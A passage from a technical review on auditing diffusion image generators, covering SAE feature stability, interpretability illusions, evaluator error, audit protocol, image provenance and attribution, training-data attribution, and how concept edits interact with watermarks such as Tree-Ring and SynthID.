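Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found a similar problem in image-recognition models. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a partner in another trained from a different seed, and measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For TopK autoencoders on the model DINOv2, the average was around 0.5. This could mean that roughly half the concepts survive a change of seed, as they interpret it, or that every feature has a partner 60 degrees away, in which case hardly any survive intact.

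The features that fail to recur may not matter much. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. Most came back in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing the unstable features had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions.

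This is less reassuring for audits of rare attributes, because the unstable features were also active less often (0.18% of the time, versus 0.44% for the stable ones). But Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs span much the same subspace. An auditor might therefore get more repeatable results by removing a group of related directions instead of one feature.

These rates may not hold for diffusion models. Diffusion autoencoders also differ in what they cover; *SharedSAE* (2026), for example, uses one dictionary for several blocks and all denoising steps. The simplest remedy is to train two or three autoencoders with different seeds, repeat the entire intervention with each, and report whether the effect on the picture recurs. Fel and colleagues instead make training more stable by requiring each feature to be, at least approximately, a weighted average of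 real activations.

An intervention's effect can stay the same even when the feature dictionary explains much less of the variance. In a single test on erased cats, SAE-Audit used a dictionary that explained 47% of the variance instead of 78%, and recovery did not change.

### Directions that create an effect

Intervening on a direction can change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion, which can arise in as few as two dimensions.

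Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and later layers respond only to the second. The activation is (4, 0) in a run that produces glasses and (0, 0) in a run without glasses. Only the first number changes with the glasses, and it has no influence on the picture, so the model must be producing the glasses elsewhere.

Now the auditor copies only the part of the activation that lies along the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the run with glasses into the run without:

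$$(0,0) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = (2,2).$$

The second number is now 2, so later layers respond and glasses may appear. The auditor might conclude that the model represents glasses along $v$, although neither original run used the second number.

Copying the whole activation shows that the effect was an illusion. It gives (4, 0), which leaves the second number at zero and has no effect. The part the auditor left out, along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, would have given (2, −2) and cancelled the effect of the part the auditor copied.

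Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove a general version of this in *Whose Effect Is It?*. To a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of copying all of it. If copying one direction has a larger effect than copying the whole activation, copying the rest must have the opposite effect. The larger effect is therefore not evidence that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly.

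Such excesses are common when researchers train a direction to have the largest possible effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark for language models, intervening on a trained direction typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that directions were trained to match the effect the network itself produces. They also note that other researchers dispute Makelov and colleagues' account of a dormant pathway. All these experiments used language models, but the algebra applies to any network.

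In diffusion models, the risk is probably greatest for directions trained to produce an attribute, such as the smiling direction in CASL. A direction computed as an average difference between activations has no training objective that rewards a large effect, but choosing its layer or strength by the size of the effect can bring back some of the bias. In either case, the auditor should report the effect of copying the whole activation as well as the effect of the direction.

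### Errors by the evaluator

Cassano and colleagues checked Qwen2-VL's judgments of artefacts against those of 18 people on 150 pictures.

| Who judged | No edit | SAEmnesia | SAEmnesia with patch replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the human raters | 0.0% | 90.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 10.0% | 39.5% | 14.0% |

Qwen2-VL's judgments and the human ones rank the three conditions in the same order, but Qwen2-VL missed more than half of the damage from SAEmnesia. Patch replacement lowers the artefact rate by about 26 points in Qwen2-VL's judgments and by 81 points in the human ones.

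In that case the errors made an effect look smaller. To see when they can create one, let $p$ be the true share of pictures with an attribute, $s$ the share of those that the evaluator recognises, and $f$ its rate of false alarms on the other pictures. The reported share is

$$r = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

If the intervention doesn't change $s$ or $f$, the reported difference is $(s-f)$ times the true one. It is too small, but it has the right sign as long as $s$ is larger than $f$. An intervention that changes these error rates is a greater danger.

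Suppose an edit gives people shorter hair, and viewers see half of the pictures as men both before and after. A classifier labels 95% of the men as male throughout, but the share of women it labels as male rises from 15% to 40%. The reported share of men then rises by 12.5 points, from 55% to 67.5%, although viewers see no change in that share. The auditor cannot detect this error from the classifier's overall accuracy and needs its error rates for each group on the edited pictures.

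Texture causes similar mistakes. One detector classified dots as a Seurat. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, some injections for Van Gogh produced a nearly uniform orange field, and the style classifier scored these failures between 0.84 and 0.93, just below the cutoff of 0.951. The classifier had to choose among five styles, and the other four presumably fit even less well. In another experiment, a CLIP-based classifier accepted completely black images until the researchers added a check for blank ones.

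Human raters can catch these errors if they label a random sample of images from every condition without knowing which condition each image came from. With a hundred images per condition, the margin of error is at most about ten percentage points. For perceived gender or age, the raters' judgments are the standard, so the auditor should also report how often the raters disagree with each other.

### Choices made after seeing the results

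Auditors have to choose a block, a range of steps, a strength and a cutoff, and choosing the combination that works best exaggerates the effect. Suppose an injection's true success rate is 10% at each of seven strengths. If the auditor generates 40 pictures per strength with separate seeds, the highest of the seven measured success rates will be about 17% on average.

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* switched from the mean to the median for computing the injected direction because the median did better by one picture on the tuning scenes. On the test scenes, the median recovered only 1 cat in 40, compared with 4 in 40 for the mean, so the paper went back to the mean. Because the test results had informed that choice, the test scenes could no longer be treated as unseen.

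Testing a single strength can also mislead, because the effect may not rise steadily with strength. In a pilot on erased cats, with a very lenient cutoff, the success rate was 50% at strength 4, 3% at strength 16 and 40% at strength 32. In 31 of 72 audits, the strength chosen by the selection rule was the highest available, so some audits may have failed only because they didn't test higher strengths.

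Comparing interventions at different steps or layers is fair only if the auditor tunes each one equally. If an auditor tries ten strengths early in the run but only one late, the early interventions will tend to look better even if timing makes no difference.

### Old models and current ones

Much of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and only some of the findings hold more widely. For example, accessories tend to lock late in other models too, but the finding that knowledge has a single location in the text encoder did not hold for SDXL.

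Cassano and colleagues' results suggest that methods can also fail to carry over from one model to another. Before patch replacement, the three methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 hid the erased object from the classifier in 78% to 95% of pictures. The method tested on SDXL Turbo hid it in only 14%, with or without patch replacement, so most of its cleaner pictures probably still showed the object. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 had extra training on the benchmark's own pictures and SDXL Turbo did not.

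Tinaz and colleagues expect transformers to learn similar concepts to U-Nets because both learn by removing noise, but they have not tested this. Even if they are right, the best block, step and strength for an intervention could differ. An auditor should therefore treat findings from older models as suggestions about where to look, and repeat the experiment on the exact version under audit.

An outsider cannot intervene inside a closed commercial generator without the provider's help. A generator that does not work by denoising has no denoising steps to intervene on. Experiments on an open diffusion model can't establish how either kind of system produces its pictures.

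### A protocol for an audit

1. Write the plan before generating any test pictures. It should fix the model version, prompts, blocks, steps, strengths, evaluator and cutoff, say whether the edit goes into the prompted pass or both, and state how large a difference will count as an effect.

2. Use the same seeds in every condition and compare the results seed by seed. Suppose the concept direction and the random one give different outcomes on 14 seeds, and the concept direction wins on 12. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. If many pictures share a scene, treat the scene as the unit.

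3. Compare the concept direction with at least 19 random directions of equal size. If it were no better than they are, it would come first only one time in 20. Add a direction for the wrong concept, to check that not just any meaningful push works (SAE-Audit's wrong-concept directions succeeded 4% of the time, against 40% for the right ones).

4. Copy the whole activation at the same site, as a check on both null results and suspiciously large ones. Record how many values the edit pushes outside their normal range.

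5. Plot a dose curve, from zero to the strength at which pictures break down, for the concept direction and the controls alike.

6. Tune on one set of scenes and test once on another, with new seeds. SAE-Audit's main experiments held back scenes but reused the seeds.

7. Have people label a sample from every condition without knowing which is which, and use their labels to estimate the evaluator's errors.

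8. State exactly what a null result covers. "This direction, at these three blocks and seven strengths, produced no cats in 100 runs" is a claim that the evidence can support, and even then the true rate could be as high as 3%. "The model can no longer draw cats" is not.

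## Can interventions show where an image came from?

An audit that follows this protocol can show what a model does, but courts, newsrooms and artists more often start with a single picture and want to know its provenance, meaning its origin and history. They may want to test any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
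| An AI system made this image | Traces that generated images have and photographs lack, with error rates for both | Which system |
| This model made it | A comparison with every other model that could have made it | The prompt and the user |
| This prompt or edit produced it | A record of the run, or a prompt, seed and settings that reproduce the file | Who ran it, and when |
| These training images influenced it | Retraining without them, or an estimate checked against retraining | Whether anyone owes the artists payment |

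Researchers call work on the first claim "detection" and work on the second "source attribution". *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) separates closed-set methods, which assume the source is on a list of known generators, from open-set methods, which must recognise when it isn't. A purely closed-set method will name a generator even when the image is a photograph. According to *IncreFA* (2026), most attribution systems still assume known generators.

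### What a model would do and what happened

In the invented example near the start, adding a concept direction raised the number of readers with glasses from 12 to 71 in 100. This result shows how the model responds to that change. Suppose the auditor then finds a picture of a reader with glasses on a website. The experiment would have had the same result whether this model, another model or a photographer made the picture, so it gives no evidence about which of them did.

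To connect the experiment with the picture, the auditor needs three further premises. The model under test must be the same version of the model that made the picture. The auditor must have the seed, prompt and settings of the original run. No other source could have produced the same result. If all three hold, the auditor can replay the run, intervene in it, and learn whether this particular reader would have had glasses under a different prompt.

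The version of a model that made an image is hard to identify from the image alone. In *Diffusion Model Attribution via Spectral Coupling of Denoiser Responses*, Meshram and Chandrasekaran (2026) tried to distinguish Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 1.5, which share nearly all their weights. Classifiers that used the pixels or frequency spectra of 1,000 images did barely better than chance. Such near-copies are common. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *DNA* that public sites host many models fine-tuned or distilled from a few shared bases.

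If someone supplies a prompt and a seed, the auditor can generate an image from them and compare it with the file in question. An exact match is strong evidence that the prompt and seed produced the image, because a 64-bit seed allows only about $1.8\times10^{19}$ starting noises, far too few for one of them to reproduce an arbitrary photograph by chance. A near match is weaker evidence, although differences in hardware or software can prevent an exact match even when the prompt and seed are genuine. The prompt is less certain than the seed, because switching the prompt late in a run often changes almost nothing, so two runs with different prompts can produce nearly the same image.

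The hardest premise to test is that no other source would have produced the image. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, rely on a finding by Georgiev and colleagues that two diffusion models trained separately on the same data turn the same starting noise into nearly the same picture. Meshram and Chandrasekaran cite a related result by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, in which models trained on non-overlapping parts of a dataset learned nearly identical denoising functions. An image that closely matches one model's output may therefore match another's just as closely. The auditor can replay the recipe on other plausible models, but only on those that someone has thought of.

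### A shared attribute is weak evidence

Auditors who lack the recipe may be tempted to argue from attributes: model A usually draws lawyers with glasses, this lawyer has glasses, so model A probably drew this lawyer. Suppose (with invented numbers) that model A shows the attribute in 90% of its pictures and model B in 80%. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{attribute})}{P(B\mid\text{attribute})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{0.90}{0.80} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times 1.125.$$

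If the two models were equally likely beforehand, seeing the attribute raises the probability of A from 50% to about 53%. Not seeing it would be more informative, because that would multiply the odds for A by 0.10/0.20, halving them.

Ten independent attributes with the same rates would multiply the odds by $1.125^{10}\approx 3.2$, for a probability of 76%. But attributes in a picture usually go together, as suits and offices do, so the real factor would be smaller. A rare attribute that appears in 1% of A's pictures and 0.01% of B's would multiply the odds by 100, but the auditor would need about 100,000 pictures from B to see it even ten times. All these calculations assume that either A or B made the picture.

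The formula does not include the effect of an intervention. If injecting the attribute raises A's rate from 90% to 99%, the factor for a picture from an ordinary run is still 1.125. Interventions could help indirectly by showing that a component causes a trace that other models lack. The auditor would still have to measure how often the trace appears in each model's ordinary output.

### Running denoising backwards

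Inversion tries to recover the starting noise from the finished picture. For a sampler that adds no fresh noise, the auditor can rearrange the rule for a denoising step to get the earlier, noisier state:

$$x_t = \frac{a_t}{a_{t-1}}\,x_{t-1} + \left(b_t - \frac{a_t\,b_{t-1}}{a_{t-1}}\right)\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c).$$

The unknown state $x_t$ appears on both sides of the equation because the original run computed its noise estimate from $x_t$. The usual method feeds the network the known state $x_{t-1}$ instead. Neighbouring states are similar, so each error is small. With $a_t = 0.60$ and $a_{t-1} = 0.62$, the term in brackets is 0.041, and an error of $\delta$ in the noise estimate moves the recovered state by only $0.041\,\delta$. But each recovered state is the input for the next step, so the errors can build up over 50 steps.

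Guidance can make these errors much larger. If the errors in the prompted and empty-prompt passes are of equal size and unrelated, the combined error at $w = 7.5$ is about ten times as large as either. As with edits to activations, guidance does not amplify an error that is identical in both passes. The auditor also has to guess the prompt and the guidance scale. Inverting without guidance avoids the amplification but follows a different path from the one that made the picture.

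Even an unedited file can't be inverted exactly, because the encoder only approximately reverses the decoder. Edits add further error. Compression and colour changes alter the picture before inversion begins, and cropping moves everything to new grid positions, so the recovered noise no longer lines up with the original. If the sampler added fresh noise at each step, many different sets of draws could have produced the same picture, and the actual set can't be determined from the file.

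Even an accurate inversion would not establish that a model generated a picture, because inversion gives a result for any picture. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) inverts training pictures, including celebrity photographs, as a step in tracing influence. Each photograph gets a noisy counterpart even though the model did not generate it. For generated pictures, the paper starts from the noise that actually produced them. An array of 16,384 noise values can describe far more pictures than a seed can. An auditor who reports a good reconstruction should therefore also invert and reconstruct photographs and other models' pictures, and report how well those reconstruct.

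Two older tracing methods, RONAN and LatentTracer, search for an input that makes each candidate model reproduce the image, a process called inversion, and choose the model with the smallest error. In Meshram and Chandrasekaran's test with eight models, RONAN was right 30.5% of the time and LatentTracer 44.8%. On the five models that share an autoencoder, both scored about 20% to 27%, little better than guessing among them. Some watermark detectors also use inversion, but they look for a known pattern in the noise.

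### Which model made it?

Meshram and Chandrasekaran try to identify a model by how it denoises. They encode a picture, add noise in only one of eight spatial-frequency bands (from coarse shapes to fine texture), and run the network once. They then measure how the error in its noise estimate is distributed over the eight bands. Repeating this for every band gives an 8 by 8 table. Doing so at five denoising steps and three noise strengths gives $64\times5\times3 = 960$ numbers, which they call a spectral denoising signature. The method needs white-box access but no prompt.

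The reference signatures came from 50 pictures per model, and the test used 500 more from each of the eight models. A linear classifier identified the source model correctly 99.9% of the time, and 96.2% of the time on pictures from a different set of prompts. Choosing the nearest average signature, without a trained classifier, was correct 78% of the time.

These figures may not measure attribution. An auditor who doesn't know which model made a picture has to run the candidate models' networks on it. But the paper's formula and diagram both use the source model's network to compute the picture's signature, even though the source is supposed to be unknown. If the experiment followed the formula, the classifier always received measurements of the correct network and only had to recognise that network.

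Other results in the paper fit this explanation. The classifier was still 95.6% accurate on the original prompts and 99.9% accurate on the new ones after blurring strong enough to remove most of a picture's detail. Meshram and Chandrasekaran also describe the averaged signatures as largely independent of image content. A signature that hardly depends on the picture can't be much evidence of where the picture came from, although they regard this independence as robustness. A decisive test would run all eight networks on each picture and check whether the true source stands out.

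Wang, Chen and colleagues use a clearer design that tests every candidate on the same picture. Their method, DNA, first identifies the model family from its autoencoder. It encodes and decodes the picture twice and divides the first reconstruction error by the second. A picture from that family has already come out of a compatible decoder, so the two errors are similar and the ratio is close to 1. A picture from another source changes a lot the first time and much less the second, so its ratio is high. DNA adjusts the ratio for the smoothness of the picture and accepts a family only if exactly one passes its threshold.

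Models in a family usually share an autoencoder, so the next stage compares their denoising networks. DNA captions the image with a captioning model, adds the same noise for every candidate, and compares how well the candidates estimate that noise. PAIA makes a similar comparison between a fine-tuned model and its base.

After calibration on 100 labelled pictures per model, DNA picks the candidate model with the lowest error across a selected set of noise levels. Low and middle levels work best because too little of the picture remains near pure noise.

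The test included 24 candidate models from six families, with 500 pictures each. Pictures from other generators and from photograph collections served as unknown sources. DNA found the right family for 92.3% of the candidates' pictures. Given the right family, it named the right model 96.4% of the time, and the full procedure was right 89.1% of the time. In three families, every model used the same sampling settings, and accuracy within the family was still between 92% and 99%, so DNA was not just recognising each model's default settings.

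This is much stronger evidence than a shared attribute. Among the five versions of Stable Diffusion 1, accuracy within the family was 95.1%. If that held for each version and the errors were spread evenly, a verdict for one version would multiply its odds against any other by about 77. The errors cluster between closely related versions, so the factor for the closest pair could be nearer 19. The verdict is evidence about the picture because the measurement, unlike an injection experiment, uses the picture itself.

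DNA can reject an unknown family, but its second stage assumes that the auditor has every model in the family. A picture from a private fine-tune of SDXL may pass the first stage and then be matched to the most similar public version. DNA also needs access to every candidate's network.

### Which training images influenced it?

Claims about training data concern a different intervention, which changes the training set. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues define a group of training images as influential if a model trained from scratch without them could no longer reproduce a generated picture. Retraining without every possible group is impossible, so they approximate this by adjusting the model until it is worse at denoising the picture, with a penalty to preserve what it learned from the rest of its training data. They then check which training images it has also become worse at denoising and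 rank those as the most influential.

To test the ranking, they took 110 generated pictures and a model trained on about 118,000 photographs. For each picture, they removed the top-ranked training images, retrained the model from scratch, and generated the picture again from the same noise and prompt. The table shows the CLIP similarity between the old and new pictures, so a lower number means the removed images mattered more.

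| How they chose the images to remove | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Visual similarity (DINO) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| D-TRAK (gradient-based estimate) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Unlearning the picture | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Retraining after removing random images already changes the picture noticeably, so the baseline for comparison is 0.79 rather than 1. By this measure, using DINO, an image-recognition network, to choose similar-looking images works about as well as unlearning, even though DINO uses no information from the generator. Unlearning has a clearer advantage when measured by the increase in the retrained model's denoising error on the picture. With 4,000 images removed, the increase was 0.0098 for unlearning, 0.0081 for DINO and 0.0035 for random removal.

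Similarity is still different from influence. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) scores training images by comparing small patches of them with patches of the generated picture, without access to the model, so the scores would be the same if a different model had made the picture. Scores for single images can also miss influence that many images share. If a training set contains 500 near-copies of a painting, removing one may change nothing, while removing all 500 could change the picture completely. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking doesn't capture such interactions.

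Later methods keep the retraining test and try to improve the estimate. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) reports significantly better results than earlier methods in counterfactual tests on three datasets. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) argues that estimates should measure how the data determine what the model generates, but that many track the training loss instead. It defines influence as the difference between the outputs of the original and altered models on noisy versions of the picture.

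Artists and rights holders often care about one element of a picture, such as a character, rather than the whole. Park and colleagues therefore estimate how training images influence a single concept. For a pencil drawing of Pikachu, they take the difference between the noise estimates for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". They then look for training images that would push the model's weights in the direction that strengthens this difference.

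One test used a small model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, but no red triangles. When the model generated a red triangle, 80% of the ten top-ranked training images were triangles when ranked by shape, and 90% were red when ranked by colour. D-TRAK, which scores the whole picture, returned only triangles, none of them red. A harder test was to find the few example pictures behind a newly learned concept among 100,000 others. On 48 samples, the full method put 95.5% of the examples in its top ten, compared with 4% for the method it extends.

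The red-triangle test counts any triangle as correct, whether or not it influenced the model, so a simple shape detector would score 100%. In the harder test, the examples did contribute to the pictures, but only by shaping the text vector for a new word while the model's weights stayed fixed. The method therefore found true causes of the pictures, but those causes did not act through changes to the weights, which the method is meant to estimate.

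*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the interventions in earlier sections. The method gives the network the same noisy state with two conditions, such as "red triangle" and "red circle", and records how the activations differ at several denoising steps. It gives the highest scores to training images whose differences change across these steps most like those of the generated image. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, 50.6% of the five highest-scoring training images belonged to the right broad group and 21.7% to the right exact class, compared with 45.3% and 18.5% for D-TRAK.

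This intervention acts on the finished model, so it shows how the model responds to a condition, not what it learned from any training image. Zhang and colleagues also retrained models on paintings after deleting the images their method ranked highest, which changed the models more than deleting the same number at random. But they did not compare this with deleting the paintings that looked most similar, which was a strong alternative in the earlier retraining test. They themselves call for stronger causal validation.

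### Recording the computation as it happens

All these methods try to infer an image's origin from the finished file. *Towards Computational Provenance* (Belay, 2026) instead proposes recording part of the computation as it happens and including that evidence in the output. Its experiments use generated text, but they show what an intervention can contribute when such a record exists.

He built two small networks that must pass through two intermediate states on the way to an answer. From four numbers $a, b, c, d$ between 0 and 15, they compute

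$$z_2 = (a+b+c)\bmod 16,\qquad z_3 = (5z_2+d)\bmod 16,\qquad y = z_3 \bmod 8.$$

For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), the states are $z_2 = 4$ and $z_3 = 5$, and the answer is 5. If Belay replaces $z_2$ with 12, $z_3$ becomes 13, but the answer is still 5. The answer alone therefore can't show which path the network took.

Trusted software records the value of $z_2$ in each run and protects the record with a secret key. The verified value then slightly changes the choice between interchangeable words, such as "here" and "now", in short reports about the calculation. A detector compares the wording of eight reports with the patterns for all 16 possible values. In a public test and a sealed one, each with 128 pairs of runs, it identified the right state in every pair for both networks.

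The intervention shows that $z_2$ affects the later computation, and the protected record shows which value occurred in a particular run, so neither can replace the other. The record is only as trustworthy as the software and key behind it, and Belay says that the wording proves nothing without that trust.

The method also depends on networks built to have readable states. Belay trained ordinary transformers to give only the answer, and they solved the task perfectly. But when he probed one of them at 20 places, he found no usable version of $z_2$. The best probe was right 23.8% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Image generators aren't built with such a state either.

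Belay notes that where people can keep a separate file, an authenticated record of the state would be simpler and stronger than a signal in the text. An image provider could likewise sign a record of each run's model version, prompt, seed and settings, along with a fingerprint of the finished file. An auditor who trusted the provider could then replay that run and intervene in it without guessing how the image was made.

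## How do interventions and watermarks affect each other?

A signed record helps only if someone can link it to the picture. A provider can also put evidence of origin in the picture itself as a watermark, a hidden signal that a matching detector can recognise. Some watermarks depend on the same denoising process that an auditor changes when adding or removing a concept, so an intervention could weaken them. Watermarks can also affect an audit, because some alter the starting noise that the auditor is trying to hold fixed.

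### Four places to put a watermark

The earliest place is the starting noise. Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, take the Fourier transform of the noise, which describes it as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. They replace the coarsest waves with a secret pattern of rings, the key, and generate the picture as usual. To check a picture, the model's owner estimates its starting noise $x_T'$ by inversion and measures the average distance from the key $k$:

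$$d = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\bigl|k_i - \mathcal{F}(x_T')_i\bigr|.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $M$ is the set of marked frequencies, about 314 of the 4,096 in a 64 by 64 channel. A small distance means the mark is present. On Stable Diffusion 2, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked pictures, the detector found the mark in every unaltered marked picture. The average detection rate fell to 69% when the test also included six kinds of processing, such as compression and cropping.

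*FARI* (2026) distinguishes this design from Gaussian Shading, which encodes a multi-bit message in the noise values without changing their overall distribution. Detection still requires recovering the starting noise.

*ROBIN* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2024) adds a ring pattern to the partly denoised picture, between $t = 0.3$ and $t = 0.2$. A learned prompt vector then steers the remaining steps to hide the pattern, so ROBIN is itself an intervention on the trajectory. Inserting the mark earlier changed the picture's content, while inserting it later could leave the mark visible. The detector inverts only the steps after the insertion, which took 0.53 seconds per picture, compared with 2.60 seconds for Tree-Ring. *MarkDiffusion* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2025), a watermarking toolkit, groups ROBIN with marks in the initial noise, but ROBIN adds its mark during generation, and that difference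 matters for predicting the effect of an edit.

Stable Signature puts the watermark in the decoder, the network that turns the final latent into pixels. According to Huang and colleagues, the developer fine-tunes the decoder so that its pictures contain the mark. Reading the message directly from the pixels took 0.11 seconds.

Google DeepMind's system, described in *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), marks the finished picture. One network makes small changes to the pixels, and another scores whether the mark is present and reads its message. The detector converts the score into a p-value using pictures known to be unmarked. If $m$ of $n$ such pictures score at least as high as the picture under test, the p-value is $(m+1)/(n+1)$. For example, if none of 999 unmarked pictures scores as high, the p-value is 0.001. A second test compares the score with those of marked pictures,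 and the detector can abstain if the result is unclear.

| Scheme | Where the mark enters | How the detector finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | Starting noise | Inverts the whole run |
| ROBIN | Intermediate state | Inverts the last part of the run |
| Stable Signature | Decoder weights | Reads bits from the pixels |
| SynthID-Image | Finished pixels | Scores the pixels and reads a message |

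Deliberate removal and forgery are both possible, so neither a missing mark nor a detected one proves where a picture came from.

### What a concept edit would do to each mark

The predictions in this part are inferences from how the schemes work, except where a measurement is named.

A Tree-Ring detector retraces the run with the unedited network. Suppose an auditor's edit changed the noise estimate by $\delta$ at every step from time $s$ to a later stage $e$. Inversion leaves out $\delta$ and so arrives at the wrong starting noise. For a sampler that adds no fresh noise, and ignoring how the network responds to the error, the size of the shift is

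$$\lvert\Delta x_T\rvert = a_T\left(\frac{b_s}{a_s}-\frac{b_e}{a_e}\right)\lvert\delta\rvert.$$

For example, let $a_t$ be 0.07 at the start, 0.40 at $t = 0.6$, 0.87 at $t = 0.2$ and 1 at the end.

| When the edit acts | Shift in the recovered starting noise |
|---|---|
| Early ($t$ from 1 to 0.6) | $0.84\,\delta$ |
| Middle (0.6 to 0.2) | $0.12\,\delta$ |
| Late (0.2 to 0) | $0.04\,\delta$ |

An early edit therefore does about seven times as much damage as a middle edit of the same size. Early edits are also the ones that move objects, and a picture's layout probably depends on the same coarse waves that contain the key. Wen and colleagues note that their mark appears as minor changes in layout. So moving a dog across the picture should damage the mark more than giving the picture a cartoon style.

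The network's response could make the error larger or smaller. In the earlier example of horses and cars, a deterministic sampler turns negative starting values into cars and positive ones into horses. If an intervention makes a horse from a negative value, even perfect inversion with the unedited network returns a positive value. The watermark could still survive, because one attribute may affect only a few of the latent's 16,384 dimensions.

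Some evidence suggests that Tree-Ring tolerates such errors. The detector has no access to the prompt, so it inverts with an empty one and omits the guidance term at every step. Wen and colleagues varied the guidance scale $w$ from 2 to 18, keeping it fixed within each run. Inversion error grew with $w$, but the mark remained reliably detectable even at 18. A concept edit that is small compared with the guidance term would probably leave the mark detectable too, unless the edit is concentrated in the coarse waves. An auditor can check this by comparing the edit with the guidance term in the marked frequencies.

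This tolerance may not extend to newer models. *Detection Limits and Statistical Separability of Tree Ring Watermarks* (2025) tested rectified-flow models and found that knowing the prompt mattered considerably for inverting unaltered images accurately.

A provider that knows which edit was made could repeat it during inversion, but would need to test detection both with and without repeating the edit. Huang and colleagues found that including their hiding prompt in the inversion unexpectedly made the mark harder to recover, and they left this for future work.

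An edit that ends before ROBIN adds its mark should do little harm, because the detector never inverts the edited steps. Late edits are riskier. With the values above, an edit from $t = 0.2$ to the end shifts the state recovered at $t = 0.2$ by $0.49\,\delta$, but shifts the recovered starting noise by only $0.04\,\delta$. ROBIN's mark is stronger and may withstand this. Its hiding prompt also acts during these steps, and the detector, which doesn't use that prompt, still separated unaltered marked pictures perfectly from unmarked ones. But Huang and colleagues trained the hiding prompt to limit inversion error, and an ordinary concept direction has no such constraint.

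Stable Signature and SynthID-Image add their marks after denoising, so adding glasses during denoising should make the mark no harder to detect than in any other picture of someone with glasses. But Gowal and colleagues find that some images, such as those with little structure, are harder to mark invisibly, and say that a provider can choose not to mark nearly uniform ones. An injection that damages a picture so badly that it becomes a plain orange field could therefore leave it with a weak mark or none.

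Because these marks are added after the edit, they don't reveal whether an edit took place. The message would be the same with or without the added glasses, unless the provider included information about the run. The partner version of SynthID-Image holds 136 bits, enough for a 64-bit seed and a 72-bit number pointing to a signed record. That would leave no room for error correction, so a shorter record number would be more practical.

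Concept erasure raises a similar problem when it changes the denoising network's weights. The weights introduce no mismatch if the provider generates and inverts with the same edited model. If the detector still uses the original model, the effect depends on the erasure method. Editing only the cross-attention weights should have a small effect, because it mainly changes the response to the concept's name and Tree-Ring inverts with an empty prompt. Editing the whole network could have a larger effect. Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* that safety edits may affect watermarks, but they do not measure the effect.

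### What a watermark does to an audit

Tree-Ring changes the starting noise, so the same seed produces a different picture with the mark than without it. Huang and colleagues compared such pairs using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. The average was 0.57 for Tree-Ring and 0.77 for ROBIN. An auditor who compares an edited, marked picture with an unedited, unmarked one would therefore measure the combined effect of the edit and the mark.

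It is doubtful that Tree-Ring also makes images match their prompts less well. Huang and colleagues report CLIP scores of 0.403 without a watermark and 0.364 with Tree-Ring, but Wen and colleagues report 0.363 without the watermark and the same 0.364 with it. The apparent drop probably comes from comparing scores from two different experiments.

The watermark could change how often hidden attributes appear, which would be more serious for an audit. Pictures with the same key share part of their starting noise, and that part might favour certain layouts, such as close-up portraits. Gowal and colleagues warn that watermarks built into generation can make pictures less diverse, and that this is very difficult to test for.

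To measure effects in both directions, an auditor can run each seed with and without the mark, and with and without the edit. In the earlier invented example, the glasses direction raised the number of pictures with glasses from 12 to 71 in 100. Suppose that in marked pictures it raises the number from 20 to 72. The mark would then have added 8 points to the rate without the edit and reduced the edit's effect from 59 points to 52. Running the watermark detector on the same pictures would show whether the edit weakens the mark. Repeating the test with a random direction of equal size would show whether any weakening is specific to the glasses direction.

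### Editing a marked picture

A user can also edit a finished, marked picture with a diffusion model. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026, *Editing Away the Evidence*) and Gu and colleagues explain why ordinary editing may weaken the mark. Many editing methods add noise to the picture and then denoise it under a new instruction. They multiply the picture and its mark by $a_t$ and the noise by $b_t$, so the mark's power relative to the noise is proportional to $a_t^2/b_t^2$. Lowering $a_t$ from 0.87 to 0.40 cuts this ratio by a factor of about 16. Denoising then restores a plausible picture, but the training objective does not reward restoring a pattern too faint to see.

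Both papers contain tables of detection rates, but both describe these tables as hypothetical. The numbers are not experimental evidence.

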